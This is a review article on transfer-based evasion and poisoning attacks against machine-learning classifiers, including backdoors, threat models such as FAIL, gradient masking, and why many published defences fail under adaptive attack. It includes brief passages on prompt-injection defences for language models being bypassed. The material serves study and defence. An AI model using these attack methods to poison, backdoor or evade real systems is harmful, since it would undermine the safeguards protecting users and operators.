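# Defences against transferable evasion and poisoning attacks: what has been proposed and whether it survives adaptive attackers

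## Transfer attacks and what explains them

A transfer attack is an attack on one machine-learning model that the attacker prepared on another. The attacker builds or downloads a stand-in, finds out what makes it fail, and tries the result on a system whose inner workings they have never seen. This often succeeds, so keeping a model secret protects it less than one might expect. Several proposed defences start from researchers' attempts to explain why attacks transfer.

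The models discussed here are mostly classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail or photographs by the kind of object they show. A developer trains a classifier on labelled examples, adjusting its parameters to lower its loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. An attacker can interfere during training or once the model is in use.

### Evasion and poisoning

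An *evasion attack* alters an input at the time of use so that a trained model gets it wrong. The altered input is an *adversarial example*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives the example of black and white stickers on a road sign, which fooled an image classifier across changes of view like those in real driving.

A *poisoning attack* inserts or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Researchers distinguish three kinds by the attacker's goal. *Availability poisoning* makes the model worse on nearly everything, until it is unusable. In 2008, researchers wrote spam full of words that occur in ordinary correspondence, and a filter trained on those messages began to flag legitimate mail. *Targeted poisoning* changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs and leaves its general performance alone. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by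 Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), gives the example of a street-sign classifier that reads one particular stop sign as a speed limit but handles most other signs correctly. A *backdoor* is a behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A face-recognition system with a backdoor might work normally until someone puts on a certain pair of sunglasses, and then identify the wearer as someone the attacker chose.

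A defender can usually detect availability poisoning, as NIST points out, because it lowers accuracy on ordinary test data. Targeted and backdoor attacks are harder to detect this way because they leave that accuracy almost unchanged.

### What the attacker knows

The *target* is the model under attack, and the *surrogate* is the stand-in model on which the attacker prepares the attack. *Transferability* is the degree to which an attack prepared on the surrogate works on the target. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the target's parameters and needs no surrogate. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and must either send the target many inputs and learn from its outputs or rely on transfer. According to Cinà and colleagues, most black-box poisoning attacks published up to 2022 relied on transfer from a surrogate.

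Transfer attacks have worked against commercial systems. NIST describes how researchers evaded ProofPoint's email protection by training a shadow model and applying what they learned from it. Criminals may not need a shadow model. A study of a commercial phishing detector, also described by NIST, found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. Attackers had made them with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested transferred evasion attacks on four cloud image-recognition services, from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. The attacks did poorly on average, but every kind had a success rate significantly above zero.

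### A first-order account

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2019) offers an explanation that covers both evasion and poisoning. It is based on the *input gradient*, the direction and rate at which a model's loss rises as its input changes. When the input gradient is large, a small change in the right direction raises the loss a great deal.

Take an input *x* and an alteration *δ* whose length may not exceed a limit *ε*. If the alteration is small, or the model's loss surface is nearly flat, a straight-line approximation describes what happens to the target:

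target's loss at *x* + *δ* ≈ target's loss at *x* + *δ* · *g*ₜ

Here *g*ₜ is the target's input gradient and the dot stands for the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular. A black-box attacker does not know *g*ₜ. They know only the surrogate's gradient *g*ₛ, and the alteration that raises the surrogate's loss fastest is the one that points along *g*ₛ and uses the whole allowance, *δ* = *ε* *g*ₛ / ‖*g*ₛ‖. Putting this into the approximation gives

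rise in the target's loss ≈ *ε* × (*g*ₛ · *g*ₜ) / ‖*g*ₛ‖ = *ε* × *R* × *S*

*S* is the length of the target's input gradient. *R*, the *gradient alignment*, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. A white-box attacker uses the target's own gradient, so *R* is 1 and the attack achieves *ε* × *S*. Under this approximation, no transferred attack can exceed that value.

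Suppose the limit *ε* is 0.5 and the target's gradient has size 4. A white-box attacker raises the loss by 2.0. An attacker whose surrogate has alignment 0.9 with the target raises it by 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 = 1.8, almost as much. With alignment 0.2, the rise is only 0.4. If the defender instead halves the gradient's size to 2, all three increases halve, to 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2.

In the loss that Demontis and colleagues used for evasion, an input is misclassified once its loss exceeds zero, so such a rise changes the classification only if it takes the loss past that point. An input that starts at −1.5 would therefore be misclassified under the white-box attack and the attack from the surrogate with alignment 0.9, but not under the attack from the surrogate with alignment 0.2. If the gradient were halved, none of these attacks would succeed on that input.

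Of the two remedies, lowering alignment weakens only attacks that come through a surrogate, and does nothing against an attacker who obtains the model itself. Shrinking the gradient weakens every attack in proportion. The model must actually become flatter, though, because dividing all of a classifier's scores by two halves both its gradient and its margin of safety without changing any of its answers. For much the same reason, gradient sizes are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. In the 2019 experiments, a logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

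### Unstable surrogates, and the step to poisoning

The formula takes the surrogate's gradient as given. In practice an attacker climbs the surrogate's loss surface in many steps, and where the climb ends depends on the surface. Demontis and colleagues therefore add a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss. They define it as the variance of the loss at a given point when one retrains the surrogate on different samples from the same source:

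*V* = E[loss²] − (E[loss])², with the average taken over training sets

A surrogate with high variability has a jagged loss surface, with many peaks that depend on the particular examples in its training set. An attack that ends on one of these peaks can fail even against a model of the same design trained on other data, because that model may not have the same peak. A smoother surrogate has broader peaks, which other models are more likely to share, so it helps the attacker. Smoothness in the target model helps the defender instead.

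A poisoning attacker wants to raise the trained model's loss on clean data outside its training set. Moving a poisoned training example changes the parameters the model learns, which changes this loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the poisoned example gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and the rate at which it rises. With this gradient in place of the ordinary input gradient, the same derivation gives the same three factors.

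Poisoning attacks take far more computation, since the gradient has to account for training itself. Cinà and colleagues say the computation required by the standard method grows with the cube of the number of parameters, which makes it infeasible for modern networks with millions of them. This is the main reason the evidence on poisoning comes from such small models.

A large gradient also means something different here. For support vector machines, a family of classifiers, the poisoning gradient is proportional to the weight that training assigns to the poisoned example. That weight is larger when regularisation (a training penalty that keeps a model simple) is weak. Strong regularisation therefore limits how far a single bad example can pull the model. Later defences apply the same idea by explicitly capping the influence of training examples.

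### How well the account fits

Demontis and colleagues tested the three factors on three two-class problems: telling handwritten eights from nines, malicious Android apps from legitimate ones, and one famous person's face from those of five others. They ran evasion attacks on the digits and apps, and poisoning attacks on the digits and faces. The models were linear classifiers, support vector machines with curved boundaries, random forests and small neural networks, most with just two hidden layers. For nearly every learning algorithm, they trained a complex, weakly regularised version and a simple, strongly regularised one.

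The attacker in these tests never queried the target, but knew how it represented its inputs and had training data from the same source. In the evasion tests on digits, this data consisted of 5,900 images not used to train the target. NIST lists such knowledge among the common assumptions of "gray-box" attacks, which fall between white-box and black-box. Cutting the attacker's data to a fifth made little difference to how well evasion attacks from simple surrogates transferred.

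In each family, the simpler, more strongly regularised model had smaller gradients and, as the formula predicts, a lower error under white-box evasion. The difference was statistically significant. At the smallest of three limits on the alteration, the weakly regularised linear support vector machine misclassified 96 per cent of the digits and the strongly regularised one 19 per cent. For the neural networks, the figures were about a third and about a fifth. But regularisation only meant that attacks needed larger alterations to succeed, and at the largest limit all of these models misclassified every digit.

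Strong regularisation also helped against poisoning, but with more exceptions. When 5 per cent of the digit training set was poison, the error of the weakly regularised linear machine rose from 4 to 30 per cent, and that of the strongly regularised one rose to 6 per cent. At 20 per cent poison, the errors were 34 and 9 per cent. For ridge classifiers, another linear family, strong regularisation no longer helped at 20 per cent poison, and both versions had an error of 32 per cent.

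For alignment, the paper reports two correlations over all pairs of surrogate and target. The first is between alignment and how similar the alteration found on the surrogate is to the one a white-box attacker would have found on the target. The second is between alignment and the ratio of black-box to white-box error, which measures how much of a white-box attack's damage the transferred attack did.

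| Attack and data | Alignment and similarity of alterations | Alignment and ratio of black-box to white-box error |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, digits | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Evasion, Android malware | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Poisoning, digits | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Poisoning, faces | 0.45 | 0.31 |

The fit with damage, which is what a defender cares about, is much looser for poisoning than for evasion. A correlation of 0.31 is statistically distinguishable from zero in these data, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. In some poisoning tests the transferred attack did more harm than the white-box attack, which the first-order formula does not allow. The authors attribute this to the white-box attack getting stuck on a poor local peak of the target's own loss, while a smoother surrogate can lead to a better one. Simple surrogates produced the most transferable evasion attacks, whereas the best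 surrogates for poisoning were generally about as regularised as the target, and low variability mattered less.

Other groups have since studied gradient alignment in evasion attacks on image networks. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018), alignment almost perfectly predicted transfer between differently defended versions of a small network. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) covers larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Over the course of the surrogates' training, better alignment went with lower target accuracy after the attack for every pair of networks, with correlations between −0.53 and −0.99.

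The exception is a small comparison in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026), where the correlation between alignment and transferred damage was 0.20 and indistinguishable from zero. Some attacks affected targets even though their alignment with those targets was no greater than a random alteration's would be. The paper attributes the null result to a fault in how a surrogate was fitted, so the result is weak evidence against the account, but it does suggest that alignment figures are unreliable when the surrogate is poorly fitted.

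The claim about simple surrogates has held up less well outside the laboratory. Mao and colleagues found that a surrogate of medium depth could outperform both a shallower and a deeper one on the cloud services. This does not directly contradict Demontis and colleagues, because they measured complexity by smoothness, while Mao and colleagues measured it by the number of layers and parameters. Mao and colleagues could not see the gradients of the commercial models, but they confirmed the finding about gradient size on their own models.

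The 2019 experiments used only two-class problems, so they don't show whether an attacker can steer a model towards a particular wrong answer among several. They also covered only availability poisoning, so they don't measure the effect of targeted attacks or backdoors, which a drop in accuracy does not reveal. The experiments tested neural networks only against poison computed on simpler models, because there was no efficient way to compute it on the networks themselves. Three years later, Cinà and colleagues still considered practical availability poisoning of deep networks an open problem, and thought it unclear whether such attacks could seriously harm these networks in realistic conditions.

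### Random forests

Results on random forests are the hardest to fit into a simple division of models into "robust" and "fragile". A forest combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree puts an input through a series of threshold tests, such as whether a particular pixel is brighter than a set value, until it reaches an answer. A tree has no gradient, so Demontis and colleagues could not attack forests directly and relied entirely on attacks transferred from other models.

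On the digits, forests were the weakest targets under small evasion attacks. Their error rose from 2 per cent to between 42 and 54 per cent, depending on the surrogate, while guessing would give 50 per cent in a two-class problem. No other kind of model exceeded 28 per cent error under the same attacks. The trees contained thresholds such as 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training picks thresholds from values that occur in the data, so when a pixel is nearly always black in one class, its threshold ends up very close to black. A tiny change to that pixel then sends the image down the wrong branch. The attacks altered almost every pixel slightly, so they were likely to cross some threshold on every path.

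The order reversed when the attacker could make larger changes. At the largest limit, the forests got between 51 and 78 per cent of the digits wrong, while most attacks on the other models produced error rates of 90 per cent or more. On Android malware, at most 15 per cent of the malicious apps evaded the forests at any limit. The attacker there could change only a few features of each app, too few to affect most of the trees.

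Poisoning barely affected the forests trained to classify digits. With a fifth of the training set poisoned, their error was 5 to 6 per cent, against 5 per cent without poison, while some linear classifiers exceeded 30 per cent. The authors suggest that a forest has enough capacity to accommodate odd examples without changing how it treats the rest. The same model was close to useless against evasion on the same task, so a defender cannot take a good result on either attack as evidence about the other.

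The 5 per cent figure measures how forests cope with poison made for support vector machines, logistic classifiers and ridge classifiers, so it does not estimate the worst an attacker could do to them. In 2019 the authors knew of no poisoning attack made for forests. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) introduced the first white-box poisoning attack aimed at decision trees and extended it to forests. The attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm but can change only labels. The attacks outperformed existing baselines in effectiveness, efficiency or both, and two representative defences reduced the harm without stopping it.

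### From explanation to defence

Demontis and colleagues recommend keeping gradients small by choosing simpler, more strongly regularised models, as long as they still do the job, since too much regularisation leaves a model unable to fit the task at all. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, is another way to make a model less sensitive to small changes in its input.

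Other work has inferred from the role of alignment that defenders could use *model diversity*, meaning differences between models that make them fail on different attacks. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* proposes training models to have perpendicular gradients, arguing that this could sharply reduce transfer between them. Later theory derives bounds on transfer between models that are both smooth and poorly aligned. However, the defender does not know which surrogate the attacker will use, and so cannot measure how well it aligns with the defended models. Low alignment among the defender's own models does not guarantee protection against the attacker's surrogate.

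Making models simpler can also make them less diverse, as the digit experiments show. Two weakly regularised linear machines trained on different images had an average alignment of 0.14, while two strongly regularised ones had 0.88. Regularisation made the gradients smaller but also made separately trained models more alike. The strongly regularised machine still had the lower error under transferred attacks, but its advantage was much smaller than in the white-box setting. Against the worst transferred attack at the smallest limit, the error was 28 per cent for the weakly regularised machine and 14 per cent for the strongly regularised one, compared with 96 and 19 per cent when the attacker had the model itself. A defender concerned only about transfer therefore gains less from regularisation than one who fears that the model will leak.

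The attacker chooses the surrogate, so a defender can influence the variability of its loss only through the models that they or others publish. Robust public models may make good surrogates. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), attacks prepared on adversarially trained networks worked more reliably across a wide range of other designs than attacks prepared on ordinary networks. However, across 68 defended image models in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a model's robustness did not predict how well attacks transferred from it. Having a defence at all may matter more than its strength, although the two comparisons used different models and attacks. Either way, there is a case for keeping a deployed model unlike the public ones.

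*Data sanitisation* is the removal of suspicious examples from a training set before training. Cinà and colleagues explain that it relies on poison having to differ from the rest of the data to affect training, which makes the poison detectable. The 2019 study did not test any such filter, but its poisoned digits bear on this assumption. The digits that harmed simple models had large, visible changes, while those that harmed complex models had only minimal changes, so a filter that looks for odd images would have had much less to detect.

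## What it means to test a defence against an adaptive attacker

Every defence rests on an assumption about attacks, for example that poisoned examples look different from the rest of the training data. An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and designs an attack against it, which can include setting out to break that assumption. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) adds that the attacker starts work only after the designers have specified the defence completely, and gets another turn if they then change it. The only restrictions on the attacker are those in the *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

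### Levels of knowledge in evasion

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods against three kinds of attacker. The zero-knowledge attacker prepares examples on the unprotected model, unaware that a detector exists. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the detection method and how it was trained, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data, and so relies on transfer from a surrogate trained on similar data. The perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters. Other threat models add an attacker between the last two, who can also send inputs to the target and see its outputs. Athalye and colleagues think a convincing threat model should grant at least this query access, along with knowledge of the model's architecture and training algorithm.

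How much the attacker knows greatly affects the result. One of the detectors gave a digit classifier an extra class for adversarial examples, and it caught 98.5 per cent of the examples from an attacker who did not know about it. When the attacker knew its parameters, every attack succeeded, and the average alteration was only about 10 per cent larger than on the unprotected model. Of the ten methods, five added no robustness against an attacker with perfect knowledge, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

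Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the zero-knowledge test a bare minimum that gives no evidence of how a defence will fare against later attacks. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design is public. Defenders may still keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness for each input meets these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the outputs with what they expected.

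### Levels of knowledge in poisoning

A poisoning attacker may know only that the trainer filters the data, may know which filter the trainer uses, or may know the filter and also have the clean data that the poison will be mixed into. Access to the clean data matters because many filters work by comparing each example with the rest.

These levels are not strictly ordered. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), the attacker knows the training data, the model and its objective, but not the defence. A single attack, designed to be inconspicuous in general, got past existing defences for models that predict a number, and some defended models did worse than an unprotected one.

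*TRIS* (2026) defines four levels of attacker knowledge about a filter that guards against planted documents in a collection a language model consults. At the first level, the attacker does not know the filter exists. At the second, they know it exists but not its parameters. At the third, they also know which model it uses as a judge, and at the fourth they know everything, including the thresholds. The paper tests only the first two levels and calls this its most important limitation.

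The threat model in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) is more demanding. The attacker knows the defence and the architecture and has all the clean data, but cannot interfere after releasing the poisoned data. The defence relies on models learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones, so one adaptive attack slowed that learning down. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99.99 per cent to zero.

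Many backdoor defences have not been tested against an adaptive attacker. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defences and found that about 58 per cent considered one. The share was higher at security conferences (67 per cent) than at AI conferences (55 per cent). Defences can also fail on harder data, even without an adaptive attacker. When the researchers ran representative defences against five common attacks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, only one both stopped the backdoors and kept the model accurate.

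### The FAIL model

"White-box" and "black-box" are too coarse for many real systems. A malware detector may use a well-known learning algorithm on private data, with some public features and some secret ones. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, therefore describe an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials give the model its name:

- **Features:** which features of the input the attacker knows.
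- **Algorithm:** how much they know about the learning algorithm, including the architecture and parameters.
- **Instances:** which training examples they have.
- **Leverage:** which features they can change.

The last of these concerns what the attacker can do more than what the attacker knows. For example, someone trying to mislead a system that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit can post messages on Twitter, but cannot edit the official vulnerability databases that the system also uses.

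Suciu and colleagues restricted one dimension at a time and measured how often attacks worked on the target. They used an existing evasion attack on a small digit-recognition network and their own targeted poisoning attack on two other classifiers. The table gives success rates in per cent, with a range where they tried several degrees of restriction.

| Restriction on the attacker | Evasion, digits | Poisoning, CIFAR-10 photographs | Poisoning, Android malware |
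|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 74 | 50 |
| Some features unknown | 3–7 | 67–74 | 5–13 |
| Algorithm or architecture not fully known | 10–20 | 68–72 | 42–48 |
| Only part of the training set known | 18 | 76 | 27 |
| Only some features changeable | 4–80 | 72–79 | 32 |

Hiding the architecture did little against poisoning. Hiding features nearly stopped the attack on the malware detector but did not help on the photographs, where the hidden features were the borders of the images. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the borders carry little that is specific to any one image. The attackers also misjudged their chances. With four-fifths of the malware features hidden, 79 per cent of the poisoning attacks seemed to work on the surrogate.

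The evasion figures are relevant to how far transfer results generalise. Earlier work found that an attacker's choice of architecture hardly mattered. Suciu and colleagues think the way attackers in that work expanded their training data made their surrogates unusually close to the target. Still, each column describes one attack, and a better attack might achieve more with the same limited knowledge.

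### Why a fixed set of examples proves little

A claim that a defence is robust covers every alteration within the limit, including those that nobody has tried. Evaluators often test only a fixed set, preparing adversarial examples on a few surrogates, storing them and counting how many the defended model gets right. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for failures deliberately.

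A defence can also make adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Attackers usually find them by following the model's gradient, and some defences make the gradient useless, for instance by adding a processing step that has no gradient. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks and had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers bypassed six of those completely and the other partly.

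Transferred examples can reveal such masking. One of the defences recoded the brightness of each pixel as a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80 per cent accuracy under its designers' white-box attack, but only 67 per cent on examples transferred from another model. A white-box attacker can do anything a transfer attacker can, so if transferred examples reduce accuracy more, the white-box attack must be weak. A suitable attack reduced accuracy to 30 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for adversarial training without the recoding.

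The scoring matters as well. Suppose a tester runs several attacks *a* on *n* inputs, and let *c*(*a*, *i*) be 1 if the model still classifies input *i* correctly under attack *a*, and 0 if it does not. The tester could report accuracy under the most damaging single attack:

minimum over *a* of [ (1/*n*) Σᵢ *c*(*a*, *i*) ]

Athalye and colleagues recommend choosing the best attack separately for each input and then averaging:

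(1/*n*) Σᵢ [ minimum over *a* of *c*(*a*, *i*) ]

If an image counts as correct only when the model classifies it correctly under every attack, the resulting accuracy can never be higher than the accuracy under any single attack. Suppose that, out of ten images, one attack fools the model on images 1 to 5 and another on images 4 to 8. Accuracy is 50 per cent under either attack alone, but the combined score is 20 per cent because only images 9 and 10 are classified correctly under both. The combined score matters because an attacker needs only one attack to succeed on the input they care about. An attacker who cannot query the target may not know which attack to pick, so for them the combined score is a worst case.

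Even routine choices in preparing the examples can distort a test. Most transfer attacks apply a random transformation to the image at each step, because this helps when the surrogate is an ordinary model. Jiang and Chen (2026) found in *The Scissors Effect* that it often makes the attack less successful when the surrogate is adversarially trained. On ImageNet, the transformation raised the average success rate from 44.0 to 58.6 per cent with an ordinary surrogate, but lowered it from 76.0 to 65.7 per cent with a robust one. A tester who applies it with a robust surrogate may therefore overrate the defence. The effect appeared on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 but nearly vanished on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has more classes, and the study covered only one family of robust surrogates.

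### When adaptive tests fail too

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, three of them ensembles, and circumvented every one under its original threat model. The designers of twelve of these defences confirmed the results.

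The attacks needed no new techniques. In many of the original tests, the designers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and applied it without working out what the new defence required. In others, the attack had the wrong objective. One defence used a separate detector for each class and accepted an input only if the detector for the predicted class approved. Its designers tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes when fooling one was enough, which wasted much of the change they were allowed to make to the input. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to hold. With a corrected objective, accuracy under attack fell from 30 to 11 per cent for one version and from 55 to 37 per cent for another.

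The defence ME-Net deletes random pixels from an image and reconstructs it before classifying it. Its designers repeated their attack from several starting points but did not account for the random deletion at each step of the attack. When Tramèr and colleagues did, accuracy fell from 35 to 15 per cent. Accuracy for the version with adversarial training fell from 50 to 32 per cent, which is worse than the over 40 per cent that adversarial training achieves alone. This is probably because the designers generated the training examples with the same weak attack, so the model was never trained on strong ones.

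Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the tests of these defences could not support the claims, not that the ideas behind them are worthless. They also warn against using their attacks as templates, since for any given attack someone can build a non-robust defence that blocks it. A designer's own failure to break a defence is therefore modest evidence that it is robust. This applies to the zero per cent backdoor rate in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, where the designers also devised the adaptive attack.

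The pattern has continued with language models. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*) bypassed twelve recent defences against manipulative inputs, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original papers for most of them reported attack success near zero. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes to an attack could defeat defences that did well on Google's fixed test set.

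### Who moves last

In evasion, the defender deploys the model first, and the attacker can then study it as far as their access allows and change the attack when it fails. But in poisoning, the attacker must commit to the poisoned data before training, and the trainer can then choose a training method.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, examined what this means for Fawkes and LowKey, tools that slightly alter people's photographs before they post them so that face-recognition systems trained on the photographs will not recognise them later. Here the "attacker" is a person protecting their privacy, and the "defender" is whoever collects the faces. The tools prepare the alterations on surrogate models, and the alterations must then transfer to the collector's model. When the collector took no precautions in training, the model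 misidentified protected users 55 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for unprotected users.

A trainer who knew about Fawkes and LowKey could run them on other photographs and train a model to ignore the alterations. The model's error rate was then no higher for protected users than for anyone else. A trainer who didn't know about them could wait for better models. The 2020 version of Fawkes had little effect on any model except the surrogate used to compute its alterations. The April 2021 version worked against several existing models but failed against one published a month earlier. LowKey fooled that model too, but not one that the researchers adapted from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey.

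Switching to a newer version of Fawkes did not restore protection. When half of a user's photographs carried the old alterations and half the new, the model that the new version targeted misidentified them only 6 per cent of the time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reject the idea of an arms race because a trainer who can defeat the old alterations can train on the old photographs and ignore everything posted since.

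That strategy works because faces change slowly. A spam or malware filter needs recent examples, so its trainer cannot ignore new data for long. Moving last also helps less when the attacker can predict the trainer's method, as an adaptive test of a poisoning defence assumes. It helps only trainers who keep the data and can retrain, and Abad and colleagues point out that people who download a model often have no access to its training data. Even a trainer who can retrain may do so too late if an attacker has already used a backdoor in the deployed model.

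### Raising the attacker's costs

Some researchers think worst-case tests are too strict. Suciu and colleagues argue that overestimating attackers misrepresents the threat to real systems, many of which use proprietary models and secret features. NIST describes phishing pages with simple image edits, which suggests that some criminals do not need or use anything more sophisticated. Shi and colleagues note that formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings. They think most defences make manipulation harder and more expensive but not impossible, and that such defences are still worth having. Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive tests, but agree that a spam filter whose attackers cannot see the model needs a different evaluation from the vision system of a self-driving car.

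The argument depends on how much more effort an attack takes, and for whom. Athalye and colleagues say that a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Secret features can offer more protection, as the malware results show, but once leaked they are harder to replace than a cryptographic key. Attacks can also require expert labour. Tramèr and colleagues had to design each attack by hand and thought that no automated tool could test defences comprehensively. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark to measure whether language models can break such defences on their own. If they can, attacks will require much less expert labour.

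Transfer further weakens the argument that a defence helps by making attacks harder, because an attacker who finds one attack that works on many targets only has to make that effort once. Shi and colleagues are most concerned about such attacks, which take little effort to prepare and can be used against many people at once. A defence that makes the attacker start again for each target is more useful against them than one that only makes the first success harder.

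## Smoother and adversarially trained models

In a first-order approximation, halving the size of the target model's input gradient halves the damage from every small evasion attack, whether the attacker has the model or only a surrogate. Developers can shrink the gradient by penalising its size during training or by training the model on adversarial examples.

### Penalties on weights and gradients

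*Weight decay* adds a penalty on the size of a model's parameters to the training loss. A linear classifier, for example, gives an input *x* the score *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b* and classifies it by the sign of the score. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is the weight vector *w*, so smaller weights mean a smaller gradient. But the distance from an input to the decision boundary is |*f*(*x*)| / ‖*w*‖, so weight decay adds robustness only if it shrinks the weights by a larger factor than the score. When Demontis and colleagues increased the weight decay on a small neural network that distinguished handwritten eights from nines, both the average input gradient and the error under evasion fell.

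A more direct method penalises the gradient itself. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trace the idea to a 1992 technique called double backpropagation. Training minimises

loss + *λ* × ‖input gradient of the loss‖²

where *λ* sets how much flatness counts relative to fitting the data. Minimising this means differentiating the gradient a second time, which is too expensive for large networks. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) avoids the second differentiation by estimating the penalty from the difference in loss between nearby inputs, which made the method usable on ImageNet.

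The evidence on how well gradient penalties work is mixed. The 2019 paper reports robustness competitive with adversarial training in a fraction of the training time, but notes that earlier versions of the penalty fell short. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) finds that success depends critically on using smooth activation functions (the functions each unit applies to its input). The theory in the 2019 paper suggests why. A small gradient at an input is enough for robustness if the gradient also changes little nearby, but a function with sharp bends can be flat at the input and steep right next to it.

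### Choosing the penalty under poisoning

When Demontis and colleagues tested regularisation against poisoning, they fixed its strength in advance. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, argue that such tests make regularisation look weaker than it is, because a developer with a small set of trusted examples can adjust the strength to the data. They describe the contest as

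min over *λ*, max over poison *P*, of the loss of *w*\* on trusted data

where *w*\* are the parameters that training finds on the poisoned data with penalty strength *λ*. The attacker knows everything, including the trusted examples and how the developer uses them, so this is an adaptive test. However, the researchers could solve the problem only approximately, and a stronger attack may exist.

The researchers tested it on three two-class image problems, replacing up to 35 per cent of 5,000 training examples with poison. The trusted set had 500 or 1,000 examples. The error of logistic classifiers rose steeply without regularisation, and also when the researchers had chosen *λ* on clean data before the attack. A very large fixed *λ* kept the increase small but made the classifier worse when there was no attack, especially at telling aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10 photographs. Choosing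 *λ* on the trusted set avoided most of this trade-off. The classifier did about as well as an unregularised one on clean data, and about as well as the heavily regularised one when there was a lot of poison. The chosen *λ* rose with the amount of poison and then levelled off.

Regularisation also helped small neural networks, where the attack affected the later layers most and a separate *λ* for each layer could be better than a single one. A larger trusted set did not always help the developer, since the attacker in this test used it too. The method depends on the trusted examples being clean. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out parts of its own training data, doesn't protect against these attacks because the held-out parts also contain poison. All the attacks were availability attacks, so the results don't show whether regularisation stops a backdoor.

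### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss with the worst loss an attacker could cause within a limit *ε*:

min over parameters *θ* of the average, over examples (*x*, *y*), of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of loss(*θ*; *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

For each batch of examples, the developer searches for the alterations *δ* that raise the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered examples. If *ε* is small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold, the inner maximum is the loss plus *ε* times the length of the input gradient, so adversarial training amounts to a gradient penalty. With larger limits, a search in several steps can also find places where the loss curves upwards, which a penalty on the gradient at *x* does not account for.

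The search makes training slower, and the resulting models are less accurate on unaltered inputs. In a 2023 comparison, the best adversarially trained models of a given architecture were 85 per cent accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 63 per cent accurate on unaltered ImageNet images, compared with 96 and 80 per cent for undefended models.

Larger models and more training data have reduced the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), reached 74 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of strong attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Accuracy on unaltered images was about 94 per cent. They predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 per cent with further scaling, and estimated that people would do no better, because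 some of the altered images no longer match their labels.

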